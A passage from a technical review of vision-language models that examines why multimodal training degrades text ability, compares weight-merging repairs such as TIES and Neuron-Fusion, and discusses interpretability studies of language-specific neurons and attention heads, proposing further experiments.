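Wings beat the ordinary VLM on 13 of the 16 text tests that Zhang and colleagues ran and roughly matched or beat it on images. It recovered nearly all of the lost performance on exams and reading but little of it on maths. Models whose backbones were adapted with LoRA also kept much of their text ability but did worse on images.

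These results don't establish that correcting the attention shift caused the improvement. Wings updates its backbone at a learning rate of 0.000002, a tenth of LLaVA-1.5's, and Zhang and colleagues found that lower rates preserve text ability in their own model. If the ordinary VLM used a higher rate, that could explain part of the difference between it and Wings. When Zhang and colleagues added only the image modules, text ability improved slightly and image performance fell.

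### Whether the two accounts fit together

Both accounts rest on correlations, and both could be true of the same model. A change to the query and key matrices could weaken the sink on text-only prompts and also redirect attention on prompts with images. The measures overlap because the first token is part of the text before the image. In models with a strong sink, much of the attention to that text probably goes to the first token.

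The two measures can still disagree. If training halves the attention on the text before the image in every layer, the sink may be much weaker, but the curve of attention across layers keeps its shape, so Zhang and colleagues' measure stays the same. The pattern across layers of attention to the text after the image could also change while the sink stays strong. No one appears to have computed both measures for the same set of models.

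The shift that Zhang and colleagues describe also can't directly cause losses on text-only tasks, since a text-only prompt has no image to draw attention away. It can only indicate that the weights have changed. Choi and colleagues measured the sink on text alone, so their account doesn't have this gap.

But a weaker attention sink, as Choi and colleagues describe its effects, would explain fewer kinds of loss. They predict that scores will hold up on knowledge tests and fall on tests with strict output rules, and MMLU scores did hold up in their six pairs. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, however, the ordinary VLM lost nearly 10 points on MMLU and 13 on a multiple-choice reading test, which a weaker sink would not explain.

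## What merging the old weights back shows

A VLM's language model has the same layers as its backbone, so anyone with both sets of weights can blend them without further training. Model merging is mainly a way to repair the text ability lost in vision-language training, but it also provides evidence about that loss. If a blend regains the text ability and still handles images, some of the changes that hurt text weren't necessary for handling images.

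Linear merging, the simplest method, averages each weight separately:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-r)\,\theta_{\text{VLM}} + r\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

Here $r$ is the share given to the original backbone. The vision encoder and connector stay as they are.

Suppose a weight is 2.0 in the backbone and 3.0 in the VLM. With $r = 0.1$, the merged weight is 2.9. If a model answers text questions correctly only when the weight is below 2.95, and image questions only when it is above 2.6, the VLM fails on text and the backbone fails on images, but the merged model succeeds on both. If text questions required a weight below 2.5, no blend would succeed on both.

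In the successful case, text and vision abilities depend on the same weight. A good merge therefore shows that some of the damage to text ability was unnecessary for vision, but it doesn't show that the model stores text and vision in different places.

### Three LLaVA models and their backbones

*Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compares three 7B LLaVA models with their backbones on eight text tests. LLaVA-1.5 and one version of LLaVA-1.6 use Vicuna 1.5, and another version of LLaVA-1.6 uses Mistral. LLaVA-1.6 accepts higher-resolution images than LLaVA-1.5 and was trained on better instruction data.

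The table gives each model's score minus its backbone's, in points. The last column shows the Mistral version after merging with $r = 0.1$.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5, Vicuna | LLaVA-1.6, Vicuna | LLaVA-1.6, Mistral | Mistral version, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | +8.5 | +9.8 | +5.3 | +7.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | +3.0 | +1.8 | −4.2 | −1.4 |
| MMLU (exams) | +0.7 | +3.3 | −1.2 | +0.3 |
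| RACE (reading) | +1.2 | +1.6 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | +0.7 | +1.4 | −3.1 | +1.5 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | +0.5 | +0.4 | −2.5 | −0.9 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | −0.2 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −1.8 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | −3.4 | −3.3 | −6.7 | +3.6 |

Before merging, all three models gained on common sense and lost on maths. Ratzlaff and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more than the image data. They also suggest that stronger backbones lose more, but two backbones are too few to establish this. On GSM8K, all three models lost about a sixth of their backbone's score, so Mistral lost more points partly because it started with a higher score.

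They think images teach some common sense. To check, they sampled 60 CommonsenseQA questions that a VLM got right and its backbone got wrong. In 60% of them, a picture could have conveyed the relevant knowledge, such as where cars usually travel very fast. But they didn't count how often this is true of CommonsenseQA questions in general, so 60% may be typical. Practice with multiple-choice questions during visual training could also have raised the scores.

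### How much of the original to mix in

Ratzlaff and colleagues merged the vision-language model with its backbone, Mistral, using a version of TIES, a method that discards the smallest weight differences between two models. They moved the remaining weights part of the way back to the backbone. Their printed formula has the wrong sign and would move the weights away from the backbone, but the results confirm that they moved toward it, since the merged model's text scores approach Mistral's as Mistral's share of the merge grows.

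The table gives results for the Mistral version of LLaVA-1.6. The text average covers all eight tests, and the last three columns are image tests.

| Share of Mistral | Text average | GSM8K | GQA | MMBench | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.0 | 32.8 | 55.1 | 40.6 | 51.3 |
| 5% | 58.2 | 40.0 | 62.7 | 66.3 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 59.3 | 43.1 | 59.8 | 62.9 | 64.4 |
| 50% | 58.8 | 40.8 | 14.1 | 46.3 | 13.4 |
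| 90% | 58.6 | 38.9 | 0.0 | 37.2 | 0.8 |
| Mistral alone | 58.5 | 39.5 | | | |

Giving Mistral's original weights a 5% share in the merge recovered most of the average loss in text performance. A 10% share raised the average above Mistral's own while keeping the gain on CommonsenseQA. Only RACE got worse, by a small amount. This is good evidence that much of the loss in text performance was unnecessary for vision.

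The gains on images are less convincing, because the unmerged model's scores look suspiciously low. *Locate-then-Merge* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2025) reports 78.8 on English MMBench and 64.8 on GQA for a Mistral-based LLaVA model without merging, though perhaps on different questions. The unmerged model in the earlier experiment may have given correct answers in a form the grader rejected, and merging may have fixed the form. Ratzlaff and colleagues instead suggest that merging restores language reasoning, which image questions also need. On MME, another set of image tests, both scores fell at 5% and again at 10%.

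Merging helped the Vicuna models less. Giving the original Vicuna weights a 10% share in the merge restored only about 1 of the 3 points that each model had lost on GSM8K.

### Neuron-Fusion

Yu and Ananiadou's method, Neuron-Fusion, is meant to select which changes to keep. They noticed that visual training changes a few neurons much more than the rest. They hypothesize that these neurons carry the new visual ability, while many small changes elsewhere together cause forgetting. They count rows and columns of the attention matrices as neurons, as well as the usual feed-forward units.

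If $\Delta_{i,j}$ is the change in weight $j$ of neuron $i$, the neuron's change score is

$$C(i)=\sum_j |\Delta_{i,j}|.$$

The method first selects the neurons with the highest scores. It then suppresses most of the changes throughout the model, for example by keeping only the largest individual ones. Finally, it either restores all the changes to the selected neurons or enlarges the ones it kept.

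For example, a neuron whose weights changed by 0.4, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 has a score of 1.0. If suppression keeps only the 0.4 and the 0.3, the score falls to 0.7. The first kind of restoration brings back all four changes. The second multiplies the two remaining changes by 1.0/0.7, which gives about 0.57 and 0.43.

Yu and Ananiadou tested LLaVA models built on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The table gives average accuracy on seven text tests and six image tests. Both Neuron-Fusion rows use the first kind of restoration.

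| Method | Llama 3, text | Llama 3, images | Mistral, text | Mistral, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM, unmerged | 57.1 | 64.8 | 55.4 | 63.1 |
| Original backbone put back whole | 62.9 | 48.6 | 56.9 | 32.5 |
| Task Arithmetic (shrinks all changes equally) | 61.4 | 63.9 | 56.9 | 63.2 |
| TIES (keeps the largest changes) | 62.4 | 62.2 | 57.6 | 62.6 |
| Breadcrumbs (drops the largest and smallest) | 60.2 | 64.6 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
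| DARE (drops changes at random, enlarges the rest) | 56.9 | 64.9 | 55.7 | 63.1 |
| DELLA (like DARE, but drops more small changes) | 55.6 | 64.1 | 53.6 | 62.3 |
| Neuron-Fusion with Task Arithmetic | 61.9 | 63.9 | 57.8 | 62.7 |
| Neuron-Fusion with Breadcrumbs | 62.0 | 63.5 | 57.1 | 63.1 |

Merging helps here too. Llama 3's GSM8K score had fallen from 75.6 to 55.2, and the two Neuron-Fusion versions in the table raised it to 67.6 and 70.8. However, the image averages obscure a drop on GQA. With Neuron-Fusion and Task Arithmetic, the Llama model lost 7.8 points on that benchmark, partly offset by a gain of 3.4 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions.

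Neuron-Fusion's best version beats plain Task Arithmetic by only about 0.3 points on each backbone when text and image scores are weighted equally, and some versions do worse than the simpler methods. Yu and Ananiadou nonetheless write that it consistently outperforms existing methods. The individual scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 questions per test, so a 0.3-point difference could easily be chance.

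Some of the image results also depend on how the model answers. With Mistral's original weights put back, the VLM scored 0% on ScienceQA, which is worse than guessing. Yu and Ananiadou give examples of models refusing to answer or naming something that wasn't among the choices. One question was about how to capitalise the closing of a letter, which requires no picture. Restoring the visual changes therefore also restored the model's tendency to choose one of the listed answers.

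### The method works without the hypothesis

These scores are a better test of the repair than of the hypothesis behind it. Task Arithmetic shrinks large and small changes by the same proportion, yet it does almost as well as Neuron-Fusion. Breadcrumbs discards the very largest individual changes and still keeps nearly all of the image score.

Yu and Ananiadou kept the largest weight changes because they thought vision depended on them. Ratzlaff and colleagues supposed the opposite, that the largest changes mark weights that were important for language and that visual training had degraded, so they moved those weights back towards the backbone. Both approaches recovered text ability with a modest loss in image performance, so the success of either one is weak evidence about what large changes do.

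As Yu and Ananiadou restored more neurons, image scores rose steeply and then began to fall, while text scores declined gradually. They see this as support for their hypothesis, but restoring any large set of the VLM's changes might have a similar effect. They didn't run the control that would test this, which is to restore the same number of neurons chosen at random, or those that changed least. DARE doesn't provide this control, because it drops individual weight changes and scales up the rest, leaving each neuron with roughly the same total change.

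### Seven merges of Qwen models

Merging worked much worse in Choi and colleagues' experiments. They tried seven ways of merging Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL with their text-only reference models, and none recovered Qwen2.5-VL's lost ability to follow instructions, as measured by IFEval.

| Settings | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 5% reference model; equal average | Little or no further damage |
| Task Arithmetic, Task Singular Vectors and STAR, at high strength | Qwen2.5-VL lost tens of points |
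| TIES, keeping 20% of changes; DARE, dropping 90% | The most damage, in both VLMs |

Choi and colleagues report a similar pattern on EQ-Bench, GSM8K and GPQA.

The settings explain part of the conflict with the earlier successes. Choi and colleagues ran Task Arithmetic at full strength. If they had measured the VLM's changes from the reference model, adding all of them back would simply have reproduced the VLM:

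$$\theta_{\text{ref}} + 1\cdot(\theta_{\text{VLM}}-\theta_{\text{ref}}) = \theta_{\text{VLM}}$$

That could not have lowered the score by tens of points, so they presumably measured the changes from another model, such as the raw pretrained Qwen2.5. Suppose the weight in the earlier example was 1.0 in that model. Adding the backbone's change of 1.0 and the VLM's change of 2.0 gives 4.0, which is outside the range from the backbone's 2.0 to the VLM's 3.0. A failure at 4.0 doesn't show that values between 2.0 and 3.0 would fail.

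The 5% blend and the equal average do lie between the two models, so their failure conflicts with the LLaVA results. But they leave the range between 5% and 50% untested, including the 10% share that worked best for text in the Mistral-based LLaVA.

The models' training histories may explain more. Merging usually relies on the two models having started from the same weights, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Bring Reason to Vision*. LLaVA's developers trained it fairly briefly from a known chat model. Qwen2.5-VL had far more training, and its reference may not be its direct ancestor. If its developers taught it to follow instructions separately from the reference, a blend would combine two rounds of instruction training instead of undoing the damage from one.

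Other results are consistent with this explanation. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) notes that Aya Vision was better suited to merging because its developers built it from their own best text-only checkpoint. Cohere Labs' *Tiny Aya Vision* reports that merging at 8B recovered text performance and raised the model's win rate on visual tasks by 20.5%, but that merging is untested on its newer 3.35B model. Pikabea and colleagues also started from a known backbone, and merging improved language fidelity but made performance on images considerably worse. Robot-control models go through another kind of training after becoming VLMs. For these models, *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) reports that merging with a single mixing coefficient restored little of the ability to describe scenes, and that its own, less uniform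 method restored more.

The type of task could also matter, because neither Ratzlaff and colleagues nor Yu and Ananiadou tested IFEval. But it can't easily explain the whole conflict, since all three groups tested GSM8K. The two groups that succeeded gave eight worked examples in each GSM8K prompt, while Choi and colleagues gave none. Examples may help a merged model answer in the right format.

Running IFEval on the Mistral-based LLaVA-1.6 with 10% of Mistral mixed in would take little compute and could help separate these explanations. The unmerged model lost 10.9 points on IFEval in Choi and colleagues' larger panel, so the test would show whether the merge that restored its maths also restored its instruction following. If the merge restored both, the failure in Qwen2.5-VL would more likely come from that model's training or the merge settings than from the task.

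### A restored score and the route to it

A successful merge doesn't show that the model answers with the same components as the original backbone. The Mistral-based LLaVA scored 43.1 on GSM8K after merging, compared with 32.8 before and 39.5 for Mistral itself. Returning to Mistral's original way of solving the problems wouldn't by itself explain a score above Mistral's. Averaging the weights of related models can improve accuracy on its own, so some of the recovery may not come from undoing damage.

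Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that merging can change how much a model depends on each layer. They began with a LLaVA model built on Llama-3-8B and put Llama's weights back into either the attention or the feed-forward part of one layer at a time. Accuracy on general image questions fell most when they changed early layers, while accuracy on maths questions with images rose. Some of the visual training had apparently made the model worse at maths.

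They then combined nine-tenths of LLaVA's weight changes with a tenth of those from a Llama model trained on maths. The score on the maths part of MathVista rose from 25.4 to 28.9, while the score on its general questions fell from 51.7 to 48.7. They also disabled parts of each layer in turn, and for nearly every layer this reduced maths accuracy more in the merged model than in the unmerged one. They conclude that merging brought reasoning ability to all the layers. Some of the difference could also be because the merged model started from a higher maths score.

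The merged model also wrote much longer answers to geometry and algebra questions, and accuracy rose most on the question types where answers grew most. Merging may therefore have restored the model's tendency to work through problems in writing more than it repaired any component that does arithmetic. Yu and Ananiadou's GSM8K scores could have recovered for the same reason.

Researchers could test whether merging restores the backbone's original way of answering text questions by disabling the same attention heads and neurons in the original backbone, the VLM and the merged model, then giving all three the same questions. If it does, disabling the components that the backbone relied on should make the merged model fail on the same questions as the backbone.

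## Testing where language is processed inside the trained model

Text in LLaVA-1.5 passes only through the inherited layers, so language processing has to stay in them. Testing whether it stays in the same place therefore requires a more specific claim. The claim could be that the layers that mattered most for German before training still matter most afterwards, that the same neurons and attention heads within those layers matter, or that these components still do the same job.

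A layer can stay important after vision-language training even if different neurons in it now matter. The same neuron can also remain important but respond to different inputs. For example, disabling a neuron that responds to German words in the backbone and to pictures of signs in the VLM could hurt both models for different reasons.

Equal test scores don't distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose a model can answer "Ist ein Hund ein Tier?" ("Is a dog an animal?") by two routes. The conversion route turns the German words into the vectors the model uses for English, then finds the answer. The direct route links the German words to the answer without that step. The table gives hypothetical scores on such yes/no questions, where guessing would score about 50.

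| Model | Nothing disabled | Conversion route disabled | Direct route disabled | Both disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 90 | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| VLM that kept the conversion route | 90 | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| VLM that switched to the direct route | 90 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| VLM that can use either route | 90 | 90 | 90 | 50 |

All four models score 90, and only disabling a route shows how they differ. But this test can also mislead, as in the last row, where disabling the conversion route has no effect even though the route still works.

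Real models have spare routes of this kind. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B for the letter inside a named shape in a picture. They blocked attention to the picture in the 32 heads that normally retrieve the letter, and the model still answered correctly 88.2% of the time. Information about the letter had also reached earlier tokens in the prompt. When the researchers blocked that route as well, accuracy fell to 2.6%.

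### Language-specific neurons in text-only models

To test whether language processing has moved, researchers first need to know where it was. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for feed-forward neurons that are active mainly for one language or a few. They ran Wikipedia articles in up to seven languages through Llama 2 and BLOOM, a more multilingual model, and recorded how often each neuron activated in each language. If $p_k$ is the share of tokens in language $k$ that activate a neuron, its entropy is

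$$H=-\sum_k p'_k\log p'_k,\qquad p'_k=\frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}.$$

The entropy is low when one language accounts for most of the activity. Here are three invented neurons.

| Neuron | English | German | Thai | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Thai | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Active in every language | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Almost never active | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.51 |

The first and third neurons have the same entropy because the formula uses only proportions. So besides keeping the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, Tang and colleagues dropped any that were rarely active in every language.

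They then set the activations of one language's neurons to zero, and perplexity rose mainly in that language. Choosing the neurons by activation size instead caused more interference between languages. They also had Llama 2 70B answer general questions, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10.

| Language of the question | Nothing disabled | Random neurons disabled | That language's neurons disabled | French neurons disabled |
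|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.69 |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.29 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.01 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.59 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.76 |

A neuron is "language-specific" here if it is much more active in some languages than in others. Each language has only about 5,000 to 6,000 such neurons out of 2.29 million, so the drops are large relative to the number of neurons disabled. Disabling random neurons made little difference. Disabling the French neurons hurt Spanish almost as much as disabling the Spanish neurons did, so the French neurons are not exclusive to French.

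The neurons are concentrated at both ends of the model. In the 70B version, the second layer has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four layers have more than 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues think the early layers convert different languages into a shared form and the late layers convert it back into words of the right language. In one example consistent with this account, the model answered a Chinese question with a mix of English sentences and Traditional Chinese characters when its neurons for Simplified Chinese were disabled.

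These results are useful for studying VLMs because Tang and colleagues also examined Llama 2 7B, the base model for Vicuna, which is in turn the base for LLaVA-1.5. All three have the same number of neurons in the same positions, so researchers can disable the same ones in each.

### Language-specific layers in VLMs

In *Language-Specific Layer Matters*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured neuron activity in trained VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat. They gave the models pictures with the same questions in six languages. In the 7B LLaVA-1.5, non-English questions activated fewer neurons in deeper layers, and the overlap between these neurons and those active for English rose to a peak.

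To choose which layers to train, they considered those before the peak and calculated how much the share of active neurons varied between languages:

$$\text{MSD}^i=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\left(R^i_l-\mu^i\right)^2$$

Here $R^i_l$ is the share of neurons in layer $i$ that language $l$ activates, and $\mu^i$ is the average over the languages in $L$. Only the first five layers had above-average variation. This agrees with the early concentration that Tang and colleagues found, but the measure is cruder than theirs. If Arabic and English each activated 30% of a layer's neurons, the variation would be zero even if they shared none of those neurons.

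Fan and colleagues then trained only these five layers, using about 60,000 examples that each paired a picture with a non-English question for the model to translate into English. The table gives the accuracy of the 7B LLaVA-1.5 on two sets of multiple-choice questions about pictures.

| Language | MMBench, before | MMBench, after | MMMB, before | MMMB, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 34.6 | 44.4 | 41.7 | 46.7 |
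| Turkish | 42.4 | 51.9 | 43.1 | 50.1 |
| Russian | 54.8 | 58.4 | 55.1 | 59.4 |
| Portuguese | 61.1 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 57.1 |
| Chinese | 58.1 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 56.8 |
| English | 64.7 | 64.2 | 66.2 | 65.1 |

The gains were largest in the languages where the model was weakest. Training the chosen layers gave higher average accuracy than training a random selection of layers or all of them. After training, the shares of active neurons were more similar across languages, and the overlap with English was higher.

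This is good evidence that the early layers are a good place to improve a VLM's understanding of questions in other languages, but weaker evidence about where that understanding was before. A model can learn to translate in layers that previously contributed little, and the same layers also start to process the image. Fan and colleagues didn't disable any neurons, so their experiment doesn't show which ones the VLM needed. They also didn't measure Vicuna or Qwen-VL-Chat's backbone, so their results don't show whether vision-language training changed the pattern.

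### Early English and late image words

Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge*, compared when text and images reach a form that resembles English. They gave LLaVA-1.5 a set of 100 photographs, each with an instruction and a caption in one of seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Thai.

For the text, they averaged the hidden states of the caption and instruction, then measured the cosine similarity between this average and that of the English version. They also used the logit lens, which multiplies a hidden state from an earlier layer by the output matrix to see which words score highest. They then used a classifier to count how many of those words were English. For the images, they checked whether the logit lens produced an object's name, such as "baseball bat", from the vectors for that object.

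By both text measures, the captions moved quickly towards English in layers 1 to 5, but the image vectors rarely produced the right names until after layer 20. Du and colleagues conclude that the model converts the question into an English-like form before the picture can help it understand the words.

To test whether the picture guided the early shift towards English, they replaced each photograph with random noise that occupied the same number of positions. Over the first ten layers, the share of English words differed by an average of −0.016% in the 7B model and 1.18% in the 13B model, so the shift hardly depends on what the picture shows.

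That makes it plausible that the backbone already worked this way, since Vicuna processes text without any picture. But the noise still fills the prompt with image vectors, so the test doesn't show whether their presence changes anything. Running the same captions through Vicuna and LLaVA-1.5 without an image would show whether the early movement towards English already exists in Vicuna and whether vision-language training strengthened it.

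Du and colleagues also tried to make the image useful in earlier layers by training the connector and the first ten layers on 135,000 image-text pairs in nine languages. During this training, they pulled the image vectors at the tenth layer towards those of a stronger vision encoder. The table gives the 7B model's average accuracy on three multilingual image question sets.

| Training | xMMMU | MaXM | CVQA |
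|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond LLaVA-1.5 | 32.2 | 24.7 | 43.4 |
| Low-rank adapters | 33.4 | 30.7 | 41.1 |
| First ten layers | 30.8 | 29.0 | 38.3 |
| First ten layers, with guided image vectors | 35.6 | 32.4 | 42.7 |

Guiding the image vectors clearly helped, although the model still scored slightly below the original LLaVA-1.5 on CVQA. The stronger encoder could have helped either by adding visual detail or by making the picture meaningful earlier. Training the first ten layers without guiding the image vectors lowered two of the three scores, whereas Fan and colleagues improved most of theirs by training the first five. Evidently, whether changing the early layers helps depends on what the model learns there.

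### What the logit lens can miss

The logit lens is least reliable in early layers, because the output matrix was trained on hidden states from the last layer. Earlier layers may hold the same information in a different form. Suppose an early layer represents "dog" as (0, 2) and a later layer changes this to (2, 0). If the output matrix has the row (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "the", the logit lens gives "the" at the early layer and "dog" at the later one, even though both layers represent "dog".

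The image vectors may follow the same pattern. LLaVA-1.5's encoder had already learned to match pictures with captions, so its output contains much information about what a picture shows before it reaches the backbone. The jump after layer 20 could mark where the vectors start to resemble output words, with the vectors already meaningful before then. Gandikota and colleagues found attention heads in layers 15 to 21 of Qwen3-VL's 36 layers that match a word such as "star" with the right part of a picture. Qwen3-VL is a different model, so this doesn't contradict the result for LLaVA-1.5, but it shows that a VLM can use a picture's content fairly early.

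A high share of English words is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If the classifier labels 70% of a model's vocabulary as English, a random vector would produce about 70% English words. A rise in this share from one layer to the next is more informative than its level in any one layer, but it could still reflect a general drift towards common tokens.

Cosine similarity has a different weakness. A sink token, such as the first full stop, has very large values that can dominate the average over all the tokens, making two texts look almost identical whatever they mean. Leaving out sink tokens, or comparing each caption with an unrelated English one, would reveal the problem.

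Du and colleagues caution that finding information in a hidden state doesn't prove that the model uses it, and that noise may change more than a picture's meaning. The intervention makes their case stronger than the logit lens alone would, but it tests the picture's influence, not whether the model needs English-like vectors to understand Thai.

### Separate heads for meaning and language

Gandikota and colleagues used activation patching to test what individual heads contribute. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B pictures of coloured shapes and asked in English, German, French or Chinese which shape had a given colour. The model always answered correctly and in the language of the question.

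Suppose the model gets a question in English about a circle in one run and a question in German about a star in another, where the right answer is "Stern". The researchers copied the output of selected heads from the English run into the German one. If the heads carry only meaning, the answer should become "Kreis", German for circle. If they carry only language, it should become "star", and if they carry a finished word, it should become "circle".

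They had found 32 "gaze heads" in a task about letters; these heads read the relevant part of the picture. They found 16 "language heads" by testing how much each head moved the answer towards the other language. The table gives the percentage of cases in which patching changed the concept or the language. In the second task, the model named one of 16 small drawn objects, such as animals.

| Heads patched | Shapes, concept | Shapes, language | Objects, concept | Objects, language |
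|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 gaze heads from the letter task | 82.0 | 0.0 | 9.8 | |
| 32 heads found on the task itself | 100 | | 86.1 | 0.0 |
| 16 language heads | 0.0 | 95.3 | 0.0 | 87.6 |
| Random heads | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

For shapes, the two sets of heads separate almost perfectly. Logit lens results are consistent with this. For questions in German, the combined output of the gaze heads always gave the English name of the shape, and for questions in French, it gave the English name 84.2% of the time and the Chinese name otherwise. The logit lens is more convincing here than in the first layers because the heads lie in the second half of the model and patching supports the same conclusion.

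However, the gaze heads don't have the same role in every task. They changed the object in only 9.8% of cases, and in another 15.5% the model named whatever its own picture had at the location from the other run. For drawn objects, the heads seem partly to pass on a location, and other heads then read the object there. If the important heads differ between two tasks in one model, a comparison of two models has to use the same task in both.

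The last three feed-forward layers seem to turn the concept into a word. When Gandikota and colleagues kept these layers at their original outputs, patching the language heads changed the language in only 0.9% of the shape cases, down from 95.3%. They also inserted the direction for an unrelated English noun into layer 26 during runs in other languages, and the model gave that noun in the language of the question 74.6% of the time. The translation step therefore also works on concepts that didn't come from the picture.

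### Language heads in photographs and in Chinese

To see whether the language heads work on ordinary photographs, Gandikota and colleagues asked the model in German which animals, vehicles or other objects a photograph contained. They then replaced the output of these 16 heads with their average output on English questions. This turned 96.5% of the German answers into English, while doing the same to 16 random heads left 97.0% in German.

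The main text describes these answers as non-English, but the figure covers only German. The figure also leaves out more than half of the runs, because many answers began with a name spelled the same in German and English, such as "Giraffe". On the shape and object tasks, which also included French and Chinese, replacing the heads' output with the English average turned every answer into English.

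Setting the heads' output to zero gave a different result. The table shows how often this made the answers English on the shape task.

| Heads set to zero | German | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 language heads | 99.6 | 88.4 | 0 |
| 64 further heads only | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| The 16 and the 64 together | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Gandikota and colleagues searched for the 64 further heads separately in each language. Disabling either these heads or the original 16 alone did not affect Chinese answers, but disabling both sets usually turned the answer into English. They found that early hidden states also carry the language of the question, and that the further heads and the late feed-forward layers can read it. The model therefore has a backup route for answering in Chinese, like the hypothetical model that can answer in two ways. Someone who zeroed only the 16 heads could wrongly conclude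 that those heads have nothing to do with Chinese.

The separation also depends on model size. In Qwen3-VL-4B, patching the language heads changed the language in 93.0% of cases. In Qwen3-VL-2B, it did so in only 23.7% of cases, and in 55.7% the model copied the finished word from the other run.

### Whether the machinery came from the backbone

Qwen3-VL's language model started from Qwen3, which was not trained on images. The ability to read images must therefore be new, but the attention heads may do it with a mechanism they already had in Qwen3. A head that follows a pointer to an earlier word and copies information from it could do much the same with an image vector. Gandikota and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found such pointers in text-only models.

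Some of their results for text-only prompts suggest that Qwen3-VL uses shared mechanisms for pictures and text. They averaged the difference between the language heads' output in another language and in English, then added this vector at layer 24 during English prompts with no image. The answers switched to French in 65% of cases, to Chinese in 100% and to German in 60%. A vector derived from the object task worked for Chinese but almost never for French or German. Hinck and colleagues had steered LLaVA's replies similarly, but with prompts that included pictures.

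The researchers also replaced a row of pictures with a written description, such as a star with the letter G followed by a heart with the letter D, and asked the model for the letter in every star. This requires keeping track of the letters already given. When they stopped the model from attending to its last answer, it repeated that answer in 72% of cases, compared with 67.8% for pictures. They then searched for the attention heads that track the model's place in the list, and 7 of the 16 they found also match words with parts of a picture.

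These results still come from the finished VLM. Gandikota and colleagues gave the same written task to text-only Qwen3-8B, which listed the letters correctly in only 32% of cases, compared with 89% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Researchers can't identify which heads a model uses for a task it can't do, and Gandikota and colleagues say the comparison doesn't settle whether the machinery existed before the training on images.

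In an easier version of the task, with two or three items instead of six, Qwen3-8B might give enough correct answers for us to compare its heads with Qwen3-VL's. The gap in accuracy between the two models could come entirely from Qwen3-VL's further instruction training rather than its training on images.

### Binding in different languages

Gandikota and colleagues used English questions to locate the attention heads that match a shape's name with its place in the picture. These heads may be less important in other languages, because Chakraborty and colleagues found that the step linking objects to attributes moves to later layers when the language changes.

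If this step happens at layer 16 in English and layer 22 in Thai, disabling the English components might barely affect Thai processing. A researcher who compared a backbone tested in English with a VLM tested in Thai would then see a shift that vision-language training did not cause. Researchers therefore need to locate the components for each language separately in the backbone before testing the VLM.

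Vision-language training may not have caused the model to link a noun to its adjective in later layers in Thai than in English, since a text-only model might do the same. Testing this would require written descriptions of the same scenes because the original backbone can't process the pictures.

### A more decisive test

These studies mostly examine the finished VLM or a text-only model, and none of their main experiments disables the same components before and after vision-language training. LLaVA-1.5 would suit such a test because it is known to start from Vicuna. Researchers could give Vicuna written questions in several languages and locate the neurons and attention heads that matter for each language, using activation entropy for the neurons and patching for the heads. They would then disable the same components in the finished LLaVA-1.5, with and without pictures.

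Disabling almost any large set of components does some damage, so the test needs random sets of the same size from the same layers. If $S$ is the model's score, the specific effect of the selected components is

$$E=S_{\text{random set disabled}}-S_{\text{selected set disabled}}.$$

Adding the model from LLaVA's first training stage, when Vicuna's weights are still unchanged, would be useful. The scores below are invented and are for questions in German.

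| Model and input | Random set disabled | Selected set disabled | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, text only | 66 | 30 | 36 |
| After the first stage, with pictures | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Finished LLaVA-1.5, text only | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Finished LLaVA-1.5, with pictures | 58 | 46 | 12 |

In this example, the finished model still relies on Vicuna's components for written questions but relies on them much less when there is a picture. The components still mattered with pictures after the first stage, so the second stage, not the picture alone, must have reduced this reliance.

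If $E$ had fallen to about 12 for text as well, the processing would probably have moved to other components, or other components would have become able to do it too. To distinguish these cases, one could search the trained model again with Vicuna's components disabled, then disable only the newly found components. This would impair the model if the processing had moved, but not if Vicuna's components could still do it.

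The test should also measure $E$ in other languages, since a set of components isn't specific to German if disabling it hurts English just as much. Scoring by the probabilities of fixed answers would avoid counting a badly formatted reply as a loss of understanding. The language of free replies should be measured separately. Researchers should test both zeroing the components and replacing their output with an average, because the two methods gave opposite results for Chinese in Qwen3-VL.

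Even a large $E$ in both models would show only that the same components still matter. To test whether they have the same function, researchers could take the language heads' output from Vicuna while it answers a German question and insert it into LLaVA-1.5 while it answers an English one. If LLaVA-1.5 then gave the right answer in German, the rest of the model would still respond to these heads' output as Vicuna does. A failure would be harder to interpret, because training might have changed the form of the output without changing the heads' function.

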